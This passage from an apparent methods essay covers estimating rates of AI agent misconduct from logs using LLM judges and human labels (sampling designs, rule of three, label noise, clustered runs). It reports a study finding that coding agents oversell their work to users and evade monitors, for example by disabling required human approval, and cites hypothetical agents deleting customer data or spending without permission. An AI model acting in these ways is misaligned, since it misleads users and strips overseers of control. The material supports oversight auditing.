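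(*s* + ρ/√*R*)².

The judge pays for itself when this is below one, which means that √*R* must exceed ρ/(1 − *s*). Squaring both sides and replacing ρ² with 1 − *s*² gives the condition that survey statisticians use for double sampling:

*R* > (1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*).

In the illustration *s* is 0.72, so using the judge saves money only if a label costs at least 6 times as much as a judge call. Here it costs 200 times as much. The best mix is about 14 judge calls per label, which gives the same precision as labels alone at 59% of the cost. The exact mix hardly matters, because any mix with 5 to 40 judge calls per label keeps the cost below 64%.

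Martinon and colleagues estimate that a label for an agent transcript usually costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a judge call, which would satisfy the condition for most judges. An expensive judge can fail it. At Claude Opus 4.1's $1.73 per transcript, a $10 label would cost only 5.8 times as much as a judge call, and with the illustration's accuracy, that judge would cost slightly more than it saved. Rarer behaviour also raises the threshold. At a squared correlation of 0.10, a label must cost about 37 times as much as a judge call, and a judge call that costs 1/200 as much as a label saves only 6%.

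The table compares five ways to reach a standard error of 0.25 points in the illustration.

| Design | Human labels | Judge calls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 4,475 | 0 | $44,750 |
| Random audit, judge reads whole log | 2,300 | 100,000 | $28,000 |
| Random audit, cheapest mix | 2,460 | 33,800 | $26,300 |
| Neyman allocation, judge reads whole log | 1,220 | 100,000 | $17,200 |
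| Neyman allocation, cheapest mix | 1,335 | 25,200 | $14,600 |

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, solve a similar problem for items that arrive one at a time. Earlier methods for choosing which items to label took the ratio of labels to judge calls as given, whereas this one calculates it from the costs. With the plain difference estimator and a constant sampling rate, the best share of items to label is

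√[(1/*R*) × *D*/(Var(*y*) − *D*)],

where *D* is the average squared gap between label and score. For a yes/no judge, *D* is the share of wrong verdicts, 2.08% in the illustration. The analyst should therefore label 12% of the transcripts the judge reads, at 81% of the cost of labels alone. Tuning the weight on the judge lowers the rate to one in 14 and the cost to 59%.

Under their rule, an analyst labels everything only if *D* exceeds *R*/(*R* + 1) of the variance of the labels. For the tuned judge in the illustration, this means a label must cost less than about 1.1 times as much as a judge call, rather than 6 times. The threshold is lower because their rule assumes that an analyst who labels everything still pays for the judge. The stricter condition, which gives the threshold of 6, suits anyone who has yet to decide whether to use a judge.

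Angelopoulos and colleagues also sampled items more often when the judge was less certain. They tested this on 1,073 comparisons between answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, using a small model as the cheap rater and the majority of ten verdicts from a larger model as the expensive one. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the method needed about 40% of the budget required by the expensive rater alone. That target is coarse, since 100 expensive ratings would always meet it. The researchers had taken the method's settings from comparisons between other models, and the gains were smaller when they estimated the settings from 200 fully labelled items instead. On question-answering data with human labels, varying the sampling rate with the judge's uncertainty did little better than keeping it constant.

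### A judge no better than the model it grades

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that *n* human labels combined with such a judge are worth at most 2*n* labels without it. Their theorem applies when the labels and the judge's verdicts are both yes/no, the labels come from a uniform random sample, and the estimator is unbiased. The judge must also agree with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. Under these conditions, the squared correlation between verdicts and labels is at most one half, which limits the gain to a factor of two.

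The last condition means that the judge makes at least as many errors as the model has failures. Failures that the judge misses count towards both totals. Subtracting them shows that the judge wrongly fails at least as many outputs as it rightly fails, so no more than half of its "fail" verdicts are correct. When verdicts and labels are positively correlated, the squared correlation cannot exceed that share. (The minimum of 50% agreement takes care of negative correlations.)

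Dorner and colleagues show that the limit becomes 2/ε if the judge makes only ε times as many errors as the model has failures. A similar limit holds for PPI++ when judges give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts. In experiments with 2024 models on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, yes/no judges stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one.

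A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will save any labels. The judge in the illustration agrees with reviewers on 97.9% of transcripts, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 97.1% and save none.

For an audit of misconduct, the theorem's main condition is that the judge raises at least as many false alarms as correct flags. The judge in the illustration raises 1,600 false alarms and 2,400 correct flags, so the theorem does not apply. Even so, this judge multiplies the value of randomly drawn labels by only 1.95.

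One reply is that judging can be much easier than doing the task, as Kirgis and colleagues argue. Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings are possible in such cases. Shen and colleagues get around the theorem another way, by accepting a little bias in return for lower variance.

Unequal sampling is the most useful exception for log audits. Suppose the judge in the illustration raised 2,400 false alarms, putting it exactly at the theorem's limit. It would multiply the value of the labels by 1.7 in a random audit and by 3.3 with Neyman allocation. Dorner and colleagues mention stratified sampling as a possible way to do better, but report that adding a judge's scores rarely more than doubled the precision of ordinary stratified sampling in their tests at the frontier. Their baseline already included the gain from stratifying, whereas the factor of 3.3 counts that gain as part of the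 improvement.

On real agent transcripts, an automatic judge often reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of less than two. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested 15 judges on 1,106 web-agent transcripts with expert labels. The median correlation with those labels was 0.62, and on average a judge could increase the effective number of labels by a factor of at most 1.64. For comparing two agents on the same tasks, the average limit was only 1.30, because agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves fewer differences for the judge to predict. With 80 labelled tasks, using the judge narrowed the interval for such a comparison by 13%.

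### Running a pilot

All these plans depend on error rates that the analyst has to estimate from a pilot, a small set of labels collected before deciding the size of the audit. The pilot should be a random sample from the log under audit, with known inclusion probabilities, so that its labels can count towards the final estimate as the first wave of the sample.

Labels from an earlier version of the agent are a poor substitute for labels from the current one. Li compared three judges' verdicts on patches from 35 coding agents with the results of software tests. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. A pilot on last year's agent could therefore make the judge look more accurate than it is on this year's. When Li corrected the judges' results for new versions using error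 rates from old ones, the average error in comparing the versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

The analyst should also keep the pilot separate from any transcripts used to write the judge's instructions, because the judge will probably do unusually well on those. Related transcripts, such as repeated attempts at a task, should all go in one group or the other. Chen, Guo and Li kept all images of a patient together for the same reason.

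If a pilot overstates how well the judge performs, the plan will include too few labels. In Kim's example, 65 labels and 2,000 scores give the same precision as 200 labels alone if the squared correlation is 0.7, but only 106 if it is 0.4. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value or checking a range of values.

If a pilot underestimates the violation rate among unflagged transcripts, a stratified audit loses more precision than a random one. Suppose the analyst in the illustration assumes from the pilot that 0.01% of unflagged transcripts are violations, when the true rate is 0.5%. To reach a standard error of 0.25 points, the analyst would plan a random audit with about 1,550 labels, and its actual standard error would be 0.30 points. With Neyman allocation, the analyst would plan only 136 labels, 45 of them on unflagged transcripts, and the actual standard error would be 1.03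 points. In 80% of such stratified audits, reviewers would find no violations among the 45. The standard error calculated from the sample would then be about 0.2 points, so the audit would appear to have met its target.

Even a careful pilot provides little information about how often the judge misses violations. Suppose the analyst spends $2,000 on 200 labels, 50 for flagged transcripts and 150 for unflagged ones. The flagged group estimates the share of correct flags to within about seven points. In the unflagged group, there is a 47% chance that reviewers will find no violations. If they find none, adding the same two imaginary transcripts as in wave sampling gives an estimated miss rate of 1 in 152, or 0.66%, and a plan for about 1,500 labels. That is nearly 300 more than necessary, and the actual standard error would be 0.22 points.

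If the pilot finds one violation among the 150, the same rule gives a miss rate of 1.3% and a plan for about 2,700 labels. That one transcript changes the budget by almost $12,000. Before committing the larger sum, the analyst can label a few hundred more unflagged transcripts and recalculate.

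## Rare and severe behaviour

The violations that worry a safety team most are usually the rarest. In the illustration's Neyman design, each of the 775 labelled unflagged transcripts represents about 124 in the log, so finding one violation among them raises the estimated rate by 0.12 percentage points. A change of that size is tolerable when the true rate is 2.88%, but many severe behaviours have a total rate below 0.12%.

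Suppose 100 of the 2,880 violations in the illustration were severe, such as deleting a customer's data, and the judge flagged 60 of them and missed 40. The 775 unflagged transcripts that reviewers grade would then contain 0.3 severe cases on average. In 72% of audits, reviewers would find none and estimate that the judge missed no severe cases. If they found one, they would estimate 124, about three times the true number, and finding more would raise the estimate further, so no audit could produce an estimate close to 40.

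### The rule of three

A random sample with no severe cases still limits how many the judge has probably missed. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts were severe cases, a random sample of *n* would contain none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 775 clean labels, the limit is 0.39%, or about 370 transcripts in the log. If the judge had missed more severe cases than that, the sample would have contained at least one of them more than 95% of the time.

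Doctors use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes the rule as a regulatory requirement. The numerator depends on the confidence level. At 99% it is 4.6, which raises the limit in the illustration to about 570 transcripts.

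The rule also works for subgroups, but the limit is no tighter. About 78 of the 775 labels would fall on the 9,600 unflagged runs that used a payment tool. If all 78 are clean, the limit is 3.9% of those runs, or again about 370 transcripts.

A limit can be high simply because reviewers read few transcripts. An agent with no severe cases in 100 labels has a limit of 3%, while one with two severe cases in 1,000 labels has a limit of 0.63%. Ranking agents by these limits would favour whichever one the analyst had studied most. The drug-safety review describes a similar paradox, in which the rule overstates the frequency of a side effect that nobody observed in the trials.

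When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number studied. If reviewers recognised only half the severe cases they read, the true limit would be about 740 transcripts instead of 370.

### Normal, exact and bootstrap intervals

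The usual 95% interval assumes that estimates from repeated samples follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when samples contain few missed violations. As in the earlier audits, a sample with too few missed violations also makes the estimate and its standard error too small, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true value.

An exact 95% interval uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. Its upper end is the highest rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur at least 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the lowest rate at which the observed count or a higher one would occur at least 2.5% of the time. Over repeated samples, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, however rare the behaviour.

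To compute a bootstrap interval, the analyst treats the labelled transcripts as if they were the whole log. The analyst draws thousands of new samples from them, with replacement and separately in each stratum, recalculates the estimate for each sample, and reports the range of the middle 95% of estimates. The interval can be lopsided, as it should be for small counts. But a bootstrap sample cannot contain a kind of case that is missing from the original sample, so if reviewers found no missed violations, no bootstrap sample will contain any.

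The table shows the three intervals for the number of violations the judge missed in the illustration's log, where the true number is 480.

| Found among 775 unflagged transcripts | Estimate | Normal interval | Bootstrap interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 460 |
| 1 | 124 | 0 to 370 | 0 to 370 | 3 to 690 |
| 4 | 495 | 10 to 980 | 120 to 990 | 135 to 1,260 |

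(With no cases found, the exact interval ends at 460 instead of 370 because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, while the rule of three allows 5%.)

Normal intervals contain the true count of 480 in about 90% of audits, and when they don't, they are nearly always too low. For the 40 missed severe cases, they contain the true count only if reviewers find at least one such case, which happens in 28% of audits.

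Exact intervals apply to one stratum at a time. Adding the strata's 97.5% upper limits gives a simple upper limit for the whole log, with at least 95% confidence. If reviewers find 135 violations among the 225 flagged transcripts and four among the 775 unflagged ones, the estimated rate for the whole log is 2.9% and the upper limit is 3.9%.

The judge's sensitivity is uncertain for the same reason. With four missed violations in the sample, it could be from about 66% to 95%, even if the analyst knew the number of flagged violations exactly. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends PPI to sensitivity and similar measures, but its guarantees hold only for large samples, and four cases are too few to rely on them.

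Most tests of the estimators in this field avoid the problem because they include many judge errors. When Chen and colleagues simulated judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, all the corrected estimators had coverage close to the intended level. By contrast, *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports "severe undercoverage" on a data set with rare events and a limited labelling budget.

### What financial auditors learned

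Auditors encountered this failure decades before anyone used language models as judges. A company's books list an amount for every invoice or stock item, and most of the amounts are right. The auditor checks a random sample and uses the average error to correct the total. This is the difference estimator, with book amounts in place of the judge's scores and audited amounts in place of the human labels.

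John Neter and J. K. Loebbecke tested it for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which published their results as *Behavior of major statistical estimators in sampling accounting populations* (1975). They took four sets of real accounts and adjusted the share of items with errors. From each version they drew 600 random samples of 100 items, calculated an interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the true total. The proportion should have been 95.4%. Swinamer (1996), in *Statistical Methods in Auditing*, reproduces the results for the difference estimator:

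| Items with errors | Freight company, receivables | Medium-size manufacturer, inventory | Medium-size manufacturer, receivables | Large manufacturer, receivables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30.5% | 31.2% | 23.3% | 21.2% |
| 1% | 37.3% | 41.8% | 36.8% | 30.0% |
| 5% | 96.8% | 82.3% | 73.7% | 58.2% |
| 10% | 94.0% | 97.2% | 80.3% | 62.0% |
| 30% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 90.8% | 74.8% |

At an error rate of 0.5%, about 61% of samples of 100 contain no error at all, which alone limits the coverage of the difference estimator's confidence intervals to 39%. Stratifying by book amount did not help. With 20 strata and Neyman allocation, coverage at that error rate ranged from 7.5% to 31.3%. Yet the estimator had some of the smallest standard errors in the study, so an auditor comparing only interval widths would have preferred it.

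Coverage was worst for the two sets in the right-hand columns, which most closely resemble the unflagged part of an agent log. All their errors were overstatements, just as every judge error among unflagged transcripts is a miss. However, invoice errors vary greatly in size, while each missed violation counts as one. For a yes/no behaviour with a rate of 5%, the normal interval from 100 labels would cover the true rate about 88% of the time, well above the 58% and 74% in the table. The auditing figures apply more directly if the analyst wants to estimate total damage, such as the money agents spent without permission.

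*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a National Research Council panel's 1988 review of this literature, includes a simulation by Frost and Tamura in which 1% of items had errors, all of them overstatements of varying size. With samples of 100, the true total lay above the upper end of the 95% interval 48.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. With samples of 800, which contain eight errors on average, this still happened 14.4% of the time. The true total almost never fell below the lower end.

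Auditors responded with upper limits that don't rely on the normal distribution. Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells presented the best-known one in 1963. It treats each dollar in the books as a unit and draws dollars at random, so that a $1,000 invoice is ten times as likely to enter the sample as a $100 one. For each sampled dollar, the auditor records what fraction of the invoice's amount was wrong. Arranging these fractions from largest to smallest as *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the 95% limit on the share of dollars in error is approximately

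(3.00 + 1.75 *z*₁ + 1.55 *z*₂ + …)/*n*.

With no errors, this method reduces to the rule of three. An analyst could also use it for money that agents spent without permission. If agents spent $5 million in the illustration's unflagged runs and reviewers found nothing wrong with 775 randomly drawn dollars, the upper limit on unauthorised spending would be about $19,000. If reviewers instead found one run in which all the spending was unauthorised and another in which a fifth was, the limit would be about $33,000. The method assumes that no run can lose more than was spent in it.

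In the simulations the panel reviewed, Stringer's limit held at least as often as intended, but nobody had proved that it always would. It could also be far too high, which might lead an auditor to demand costly corrections to accurate books.

### Severe misconduct in 8,600 coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, covers about 8,600 sessions of real use, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and others from Transluce's own work. A judge, Claude Opus 5, looked for two kinds of misconduct. "Overselling" means giving the user a materially better picture of the agent's work than the evidence supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening or bypassing a review process without permission, for example by switching off the rule that a person must approve a change. The judge marked a case as severe if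 it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

| | SWE-chat, any case | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, any case | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The headline figure of around 2% for each severe behaviour applies only to the SWE-chat sessions. The judge assessed 4,990 of these for evasion and 4,788 for overselling. Across all sessions, the rate is about 1.1% for each behaviour.

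Transluce particularly wanted to avoid false alarms among the severe cases. The researchers ran the judge on 100 randomly chosen sessions, checked some of those it marked as severe and rewrote its instructions. If the rate were 2%, such a sample would contain about two severe cases. The researchers also told the judge to treat a case as not severe when the evidence was unclear. They then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it, and they reviewed the disagreements.

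These checks make it likely that most severe verdicts describe real misconduct, but they don't establish what share do, because Transluce gives no confirmation rate from a random sample of severe cases. People mainly reviewed cases where the two models disagreed, so they could have missed errors that both models made. SWE-chat had only about 95 severe evasion cases, so labelling all of them at the $10 each assumed in the illustration would have cost less than $1,000.

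The checks provide almost no information about misses. The second model could remove severe verdicts but not add any. Transluce also compared the judge's results with "a small hand-labeled set of transcripts", which may have included unflagged sessions, but gives neither the set's size nor the results. It reports no random audit of the sessions that the judge had cleared, so the 1.9% is subject to the verification problem described earlier. The true rate is probably higher because the instructions were so strict, but the study can't show how much higher. Transluce found that lies by omission were harder to detect, because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something that wasn't there.

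A modest audit would have narrowed the estimate of severe cases. The judge found evasion that was not severe in about 640 SWE-chat sessions, and these are the most likely to contain severe cases it underrated. It found no evasion in about 4,260 others. Having reviewers label all 640 and a random 300 of the 4,260 would cost $9,400. If they found no severe case among the 300, the judge could have missed at most about 40 in the 4,260, or 0.8% of all the sessions.

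For rare dangerous actions, Kirgis and colleagues recommend designing the search to minimise misses and leaving the few false alarms to human reviewers. Transluce's opposite choice makes sense for showing sceptics that severe misconduct occurs in real use, but it is less suitable for an operator who wants to know how much misconduct is going unnoticed.

The severe cases were also concentrated, with one user accounting for 41 of the evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit code review rules that the agent could break. The remaining cases amount to about 1.1% of the SWE-chat sessions. The concentration does not affect the rate for SWE-chat itself, but an interval that treats the sessions as independent will be too narrow for predicting the rate among other users. In a test on broadcast frames in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), treating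 frames from the same broadcast as independent reduced the coverage of the intervals to between 25% and 54%. Accounting for the grouping restored coverage to between 93% and 95% in all but one setting, where few broadcasts had labels.

### Ways to learn more about missed cases

The most direct remedy is to label more unflagged transcripts. In the illustration, lowering the upper limit on missed severe cases from 370 to 100 takes about 2,900 labels, at a cost of $29,000, and lowering it to ten takes about 25,000 labels. Both figures assume that reviewers find no severe cases. If the log held 40 missed severe cases, a sample of 2,900 would contain at least one about 70% of the time. Finding exactly one would raise the limit from 100 to about 160, but it would give the analyst a real case to study.

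A more sensitive judge flags more of the severe cases but barely lowers the upper limit on how many were missed. Suppose the analyst tells the judge to flag anything remotely suspicious, and it flags another 10,000 transcripts, including 35 of the 40 severe cases it had missed. Reviewers can look for those 35 among 10,000 transcripts instead of 96,000. But 775 clean labels from the remaining 86,000 are still consistent with up to about 330 missed cases, although only five remain. It takes very many random labels to distinguish an excellent judge from a fairly good one.

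The analyst could instead test the judge on transcripts known to contain severe cases, perhaps from earlier incidents or staged runs. If the judge flags all of 100 such transcripts, the rule of three puts its sensitivity at 97% or more. If reviewers then confirmed 95 severe cases among everything the judge flagged in the log, the log would contain at most about 98. This limit is much tighter than random labels can provide, but it holds only if the judge is as good at detecting severe cases in the log as in the test set. The judge might miss new kinds of misconduct.

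The analyst can tighten the limit without that assumption by ruling out transcripts in which the behaviour was impossible. If the severe behaviour is an unauthorised payment and only 9,600 of the unflagged runs had a payment tool, the analyst can use all 775 labels on those runs. If reviewers find no cases, the limit is about 37 cases instead of 370. But the analyst has to be sure that agents had no other way to pay, such as a web browser with a saved credit card. It is sensible to check a small random sample of the other runs too, for the same reason that every transcript needs a minimum sampling probability.

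Several judges can catch cases that one would miss, and the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many they all missed. Suppose two judges each find 48 severe cases, and 38 cases appear in both sets. The second judge caught 38 of the first one's 48, which suggests that it catches about 79% of all severe cases and that there are about 61 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing one batch of animals and then counting the marked ones in a second batch.

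The calculation assumes that the judges miss cases independently, but two language models with similar training probably miss many of the same ones. If 40 of the 100 severe cases were lies by omission that neither judge could detect, the estimate would still be about 61. Different kinds of screens, such as a judge, a script that searches for destructive commands and a list of user complaints, are less likely to miss the same cases. Even so, it is safer to use them to find cases and define strata, and to base the limit on a random sample of the transcripts that none of them flagged.

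### When only an upper limit is possible

As a rule of thumb, if the analyst can label *n* unflagged transcripts and expects the judge to have missed severe cases in fewer than about 3/*n* of all unflagged transcripts, the audit will probably give an upper limit but no useful estimate. At a rate of 3/*n*, the sample contains three such cases on average, and the exact interval for three cases runs from about a fifth of the estimate to nearly three times the estimate.

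The analyst should then report the limit along with the number of labels, the confidence level and the definition of a severe case. Readers may take "no severe cases found" alone to mean that the rate is zero. For the illustration, the report could state that reviewers found no severe case among 775 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, and that with 95% confidence the judge missed at most about 370 severe cases in the log. The analyst should count confirmed severe cases among the flagged transcripts separately.

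It helps to decide on an acceptable limit beforehand. Showing that at most one unflagged transcript in 10,000 is a severe case takes about 30,000 labels with no severe cases among them, at a cost of $300,000. An operator who audits 775 unflagged transcripts every month could reach a limit of 0.03% after a year without a severe case. But that limit would apply to the average rate over the year, and the current rate could be much higher if the agent was updated in the last month. Sampling is unsuitable for behaviour that must never happen, because ruling out even a single missed case in the illustration with 95% confidence would mean labelling 95% of the unflagged transcripts.

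## Errors that sampling weights do not correct

The standard errors and upper limits in the earlier audits measure only random sampling error. They are valid only if reviewers label every sampled transcript and do so correctly, the transcripts are independent, nobody changes the judge or the agent, and the analyst calculates the result once. When one of these conditions fails, the estimate can be wrong by more than its interval suggests, and a larger sample often doesn't help.

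### Wrong human labels

Suppose a reviewer in the illustration wrongly marks 0.5% of the clean unflagged transcripts as violations. The log contains 95,520 such transcripts, so these mistakes add about 480 false violations, roughly as many as the real ones the judge missed. In the Neyman design, the reviewer would report about eight violations among the 775 sampled unflagged transcripts instead of four, and the average estimate would rise by 0.48 percentage points, from 2.88% to 3.36%. Overlooking one real violation in ten does less harm, lowering the estimate by 0.29 points, of which 0.24 come from the flagged group.

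Researchers usually gauge such errors by giving the same transcript to two reviewers. Reviewers agreed on whether an agent had completed its task 88.4% of the time in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) and between 89.2% and 98.6% of the time, depending on the agent, in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026). Safety can be harder to judge. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of reviewers gave the same safe or unsafe label to only 128 of 160 transcripts, although each had just four turns. Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked to judge. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), reviewers gave identical scores for the risk of tool calls 91.5% of the time, but for helpfulness only 49.6% of the time.

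Agreement can be much lower on long transcripts. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students read failed runs that averaged 156 steps, then named the agent role responsible and the step where the decisive error first occurred. Two students agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Finding the origin of a failure is harder than deciding whether a violation occurred, so these figures probably understate agreement on yes/no labels.

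Raw agreement is misleading when most transcripts get the same label. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports 86.8% agreement between two reviewers on types of error, but a Cohen's kappa of 0.47. In the illustration's unflagged group, two reviewers might each catch every violation but wrongly mark a different 0.5% of clean transcripts. They would agree on 99% of transcripts, but half of each reviewer's marks would be wrong, and their kappa would be about 0.5. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas of 0.53 to 0.57 for whether a web agent had succeeded.

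Rosset and colleagues had reviewers grade 106 transcripts unaided, then showed them an automatic verifier's verdict and reasons. The reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, after they saw in the verifier's reasons a failure they had missed. Showing reviewers an automatic judge's reasons can therefore improve the labels, but reviewers may also adopt the judge's mistakes, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Recording an unaided verdict first lets the analyst see how much the labels change.

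They also re-read 30 transcripts that experts had labelled successful for an older benchmark, and judged eight of them to be failures under their own guidelines. The reported agreement between the older benchmark's experts was 89.3%. Good agreement within one team doesn't show that another team would use the same standard for success.

A majority vote removes errors that reviewers make independently, but not those they share. If three reviewers each wrongly mark 0.5% of clean transcripts at random, the majority will almost never be wrong. But if half of those errors come from ambiguous transcripts that mislead all three, the vote still adds 0.24 percentage points to the estimate. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated audits with two reviewers who tended to err on the same difficult items. The true rate was about 43%. The 95% intervals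 computed by treating the majority label as the truth contained the true rate in only 82% of the easiest simulations and 43% of the hardest.

Their remedy is to have an expert adjudicate a random part of the audit sample. The expert can read disputed transcripts more often than others, but every transcript needs a known, positive chance of adjudication, including those on which the reviewers agree. The corrected label for an audited transcript is

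*gᵢ* + (*Vᵢ*/*qᵢ*) (*eᵢ* − *gᵢ*),

where *gᵢ* is a prediction of the expert's verdict from the reviewers' labels and the judge's score, *eᵢ* is the actual verdict, *qᵢ* is the chance of adjudication, and *Vᵢ* is 1 if the expert read the transcript and 0 if not. This is the difference estimator again, with reviewers in the judge's place. On average the corrected label equals the expert's verdict, however poor the prediction. (The analyst has to fit the prediction on other transcripts.) The analyst then uses the corrected labels to correct the judge.

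In the simulations, intervals from this method contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. Compared with using the expert's verdicts alone, the method reduced the typical error by 19% in the easiest setting but by only 1% in the hardest, where the reviewers' labels contained little information.

In the illustration, the expert could re-read the eight or so unflagged transcripts that reviewers marked as violations, the 90 flagged ones they cleared, and a random fifth of the rest. These roughly 280 readings would cost $2,800 at the price of an ordinary label. Checking only the marked transcripts would be far cheaper, but it could only lower the estimate. The random fifth can reveal violations that reviewers missed, but it makes the estimate less precise, because each one the expert found among the unflagged transcripts would count as about 620 violations in the estimate.

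Without an expert, an analyst can fit a statistical model that estimates the true labels and each reviewer's reliability together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces this approach to 1979. The basic version assumes that reviewers err independently, so it treats errors they share as correct labels. If an expert adjudicates instead, any bias in the expert's verdicts carries over to the estimate.

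### Missing labels

Reviewers may be unable to label some sampled transcripts because the transcripts are too long to read, broke off before the result, or contain data the reviewers are not allowed to see. Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs as a normal step in preparing a log, and say that whether to exclude affected logs or fill the gaps depends on the goals of the analysis. Zhang and colleagues excluded 60 of 1,200 transcripts because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence, and *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped samples that had several defensible labels. Such exclusions make sense for a benchmark, which needs clear answers. In an audit, they mean that the estimate shows how often agents broke the rule in transcripts that are easy to review, rather than in all transcripts.

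Suppose reviewers can't label 5% of the unflagged transcripts in the illustration, and these 4,800 transcripts contain half of the 480 missed violations, perhaps because many of them are long runs. An analyst who drops them and applies the rate from the remaining unflagged transcripts to all the unflagged ones will estimate an overall violation rate of 2.65% on average, which is 0.23 points too low. Replacing each transcript that reviewers can't label with another random unflagged one has the same effect.

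The safest response is to calculate worst-case bounds. The lower bound counts every missing label as clean, and the upper bound counts every one as a violation. Here the bounds are 2.64% and 7.44%, before allowing for sampling error. The gap between them always equals the missing transcripts' share of the log, here 4.8%, so even a few missing labels can add more uncertainty than sampling error does.

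Follow-up sampling, which Hansen and Hurwitz proposed for mail surveys, narrows the worst-case range. About 39 of the 775 unflagged transcripts in the Neyman design would have no label. The analyst draws 20 of them at random and arranges whatever review they need, such as a full day's reading or a reviewer with permission to see the data. These 20 represent all 39, so the weight of each rises from 124 to about 242. If reviewers label all 20, the estimate is unbiased again and the standard error rises only from 0.28 to 0.32 points. Each of the 20 that remains unlabelled widens the worst-case range by 0.24 points.

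### Several runs of the same task

Agents often attempt a task several times, and an instruction that leads an agent to break a rule in one run will probably do so in others. Suppose the analyst wants to know how often agents break the rule on this kind of task in general, and reviewers label all ten runs of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Runs of the same task partly repeat the same information. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which this increases the variance:

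1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the within-task correlation, the share of the variance that lies between tasks. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 1,000 labels therefore give about as much precision as 270 independent ones, and the standard error of an audit without a judge rises from 0.53 to 1.02 points.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this correlation for task success by running agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, the correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level. At 0.774, with ten runs per task, 1,000 labels would provide about as much information as 125 independent labels. The correlation for rule-breaking may differ, so the analyst should estimate it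 from a pilot.

For a fixed number of labels, covering more tasks with fewer runs each gives a more precise estimate. The variance of the estimated rate is the between-task variance divided by the number of tasks, plus the within-task variance divided by the total number of runs. Only the first term depends on how the analyst spreads the labels across tasks. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3.

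| Tasks | Runs labelled per task | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.3 | 770 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 270 |

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the same strategy, but they also give a standard error formula that treats every run as independent. In the illustration, that formula would give a standard error of 0.53 points for all four designs.

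The analyst can control the spread by drawing tasks first and then runs within them. If the illustration's log had 10,000 tasks with ten runs each, drawing 500 tasks and then two runs from each would give every transcript an inclusion probability of 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% and a weight of 100. Each run sampled from a task with 50 runs would have a weight of 500. The analyst then calculates the standard error from the differences between task totals, as if each task were a single observation.

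Labelling several runs per task can still save time, because reviewers have to understand each task only once. The best number of runs per task is about √[*k*(1 − ρ)/ρ], where *k* is the time needed to learn the task divided by the time needed to read one run, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If learning a task takes as long as reading four runs, and the correlation is 0.3, the best number is about three.

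If the question concerns only this log and the analyst draws transcripts individually at random, the usual standard error is correct however similar the runs are. If the question extends beyond this log, the standard error would be only slightly larger, because a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would seldom include the same task twice. The design effect would be about 1.03.

### Changes to the judge, the agent or the rubric

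Updating the judge midway doesn't bias a random audit of the whole log, because the difference estimator works with any mixture of scores. But applying a correction estimated before the update to scores from after it can give the wrong rate. Suppose the judge flags 4% of transcripts before the update and 2% afterwards, while agents break the rule in 2.88% of runs in both periods. Subtracting the old gap of 1.12 points from the new figure gives 0.88%, so violations would appear to have fallen by more than two-thirds.

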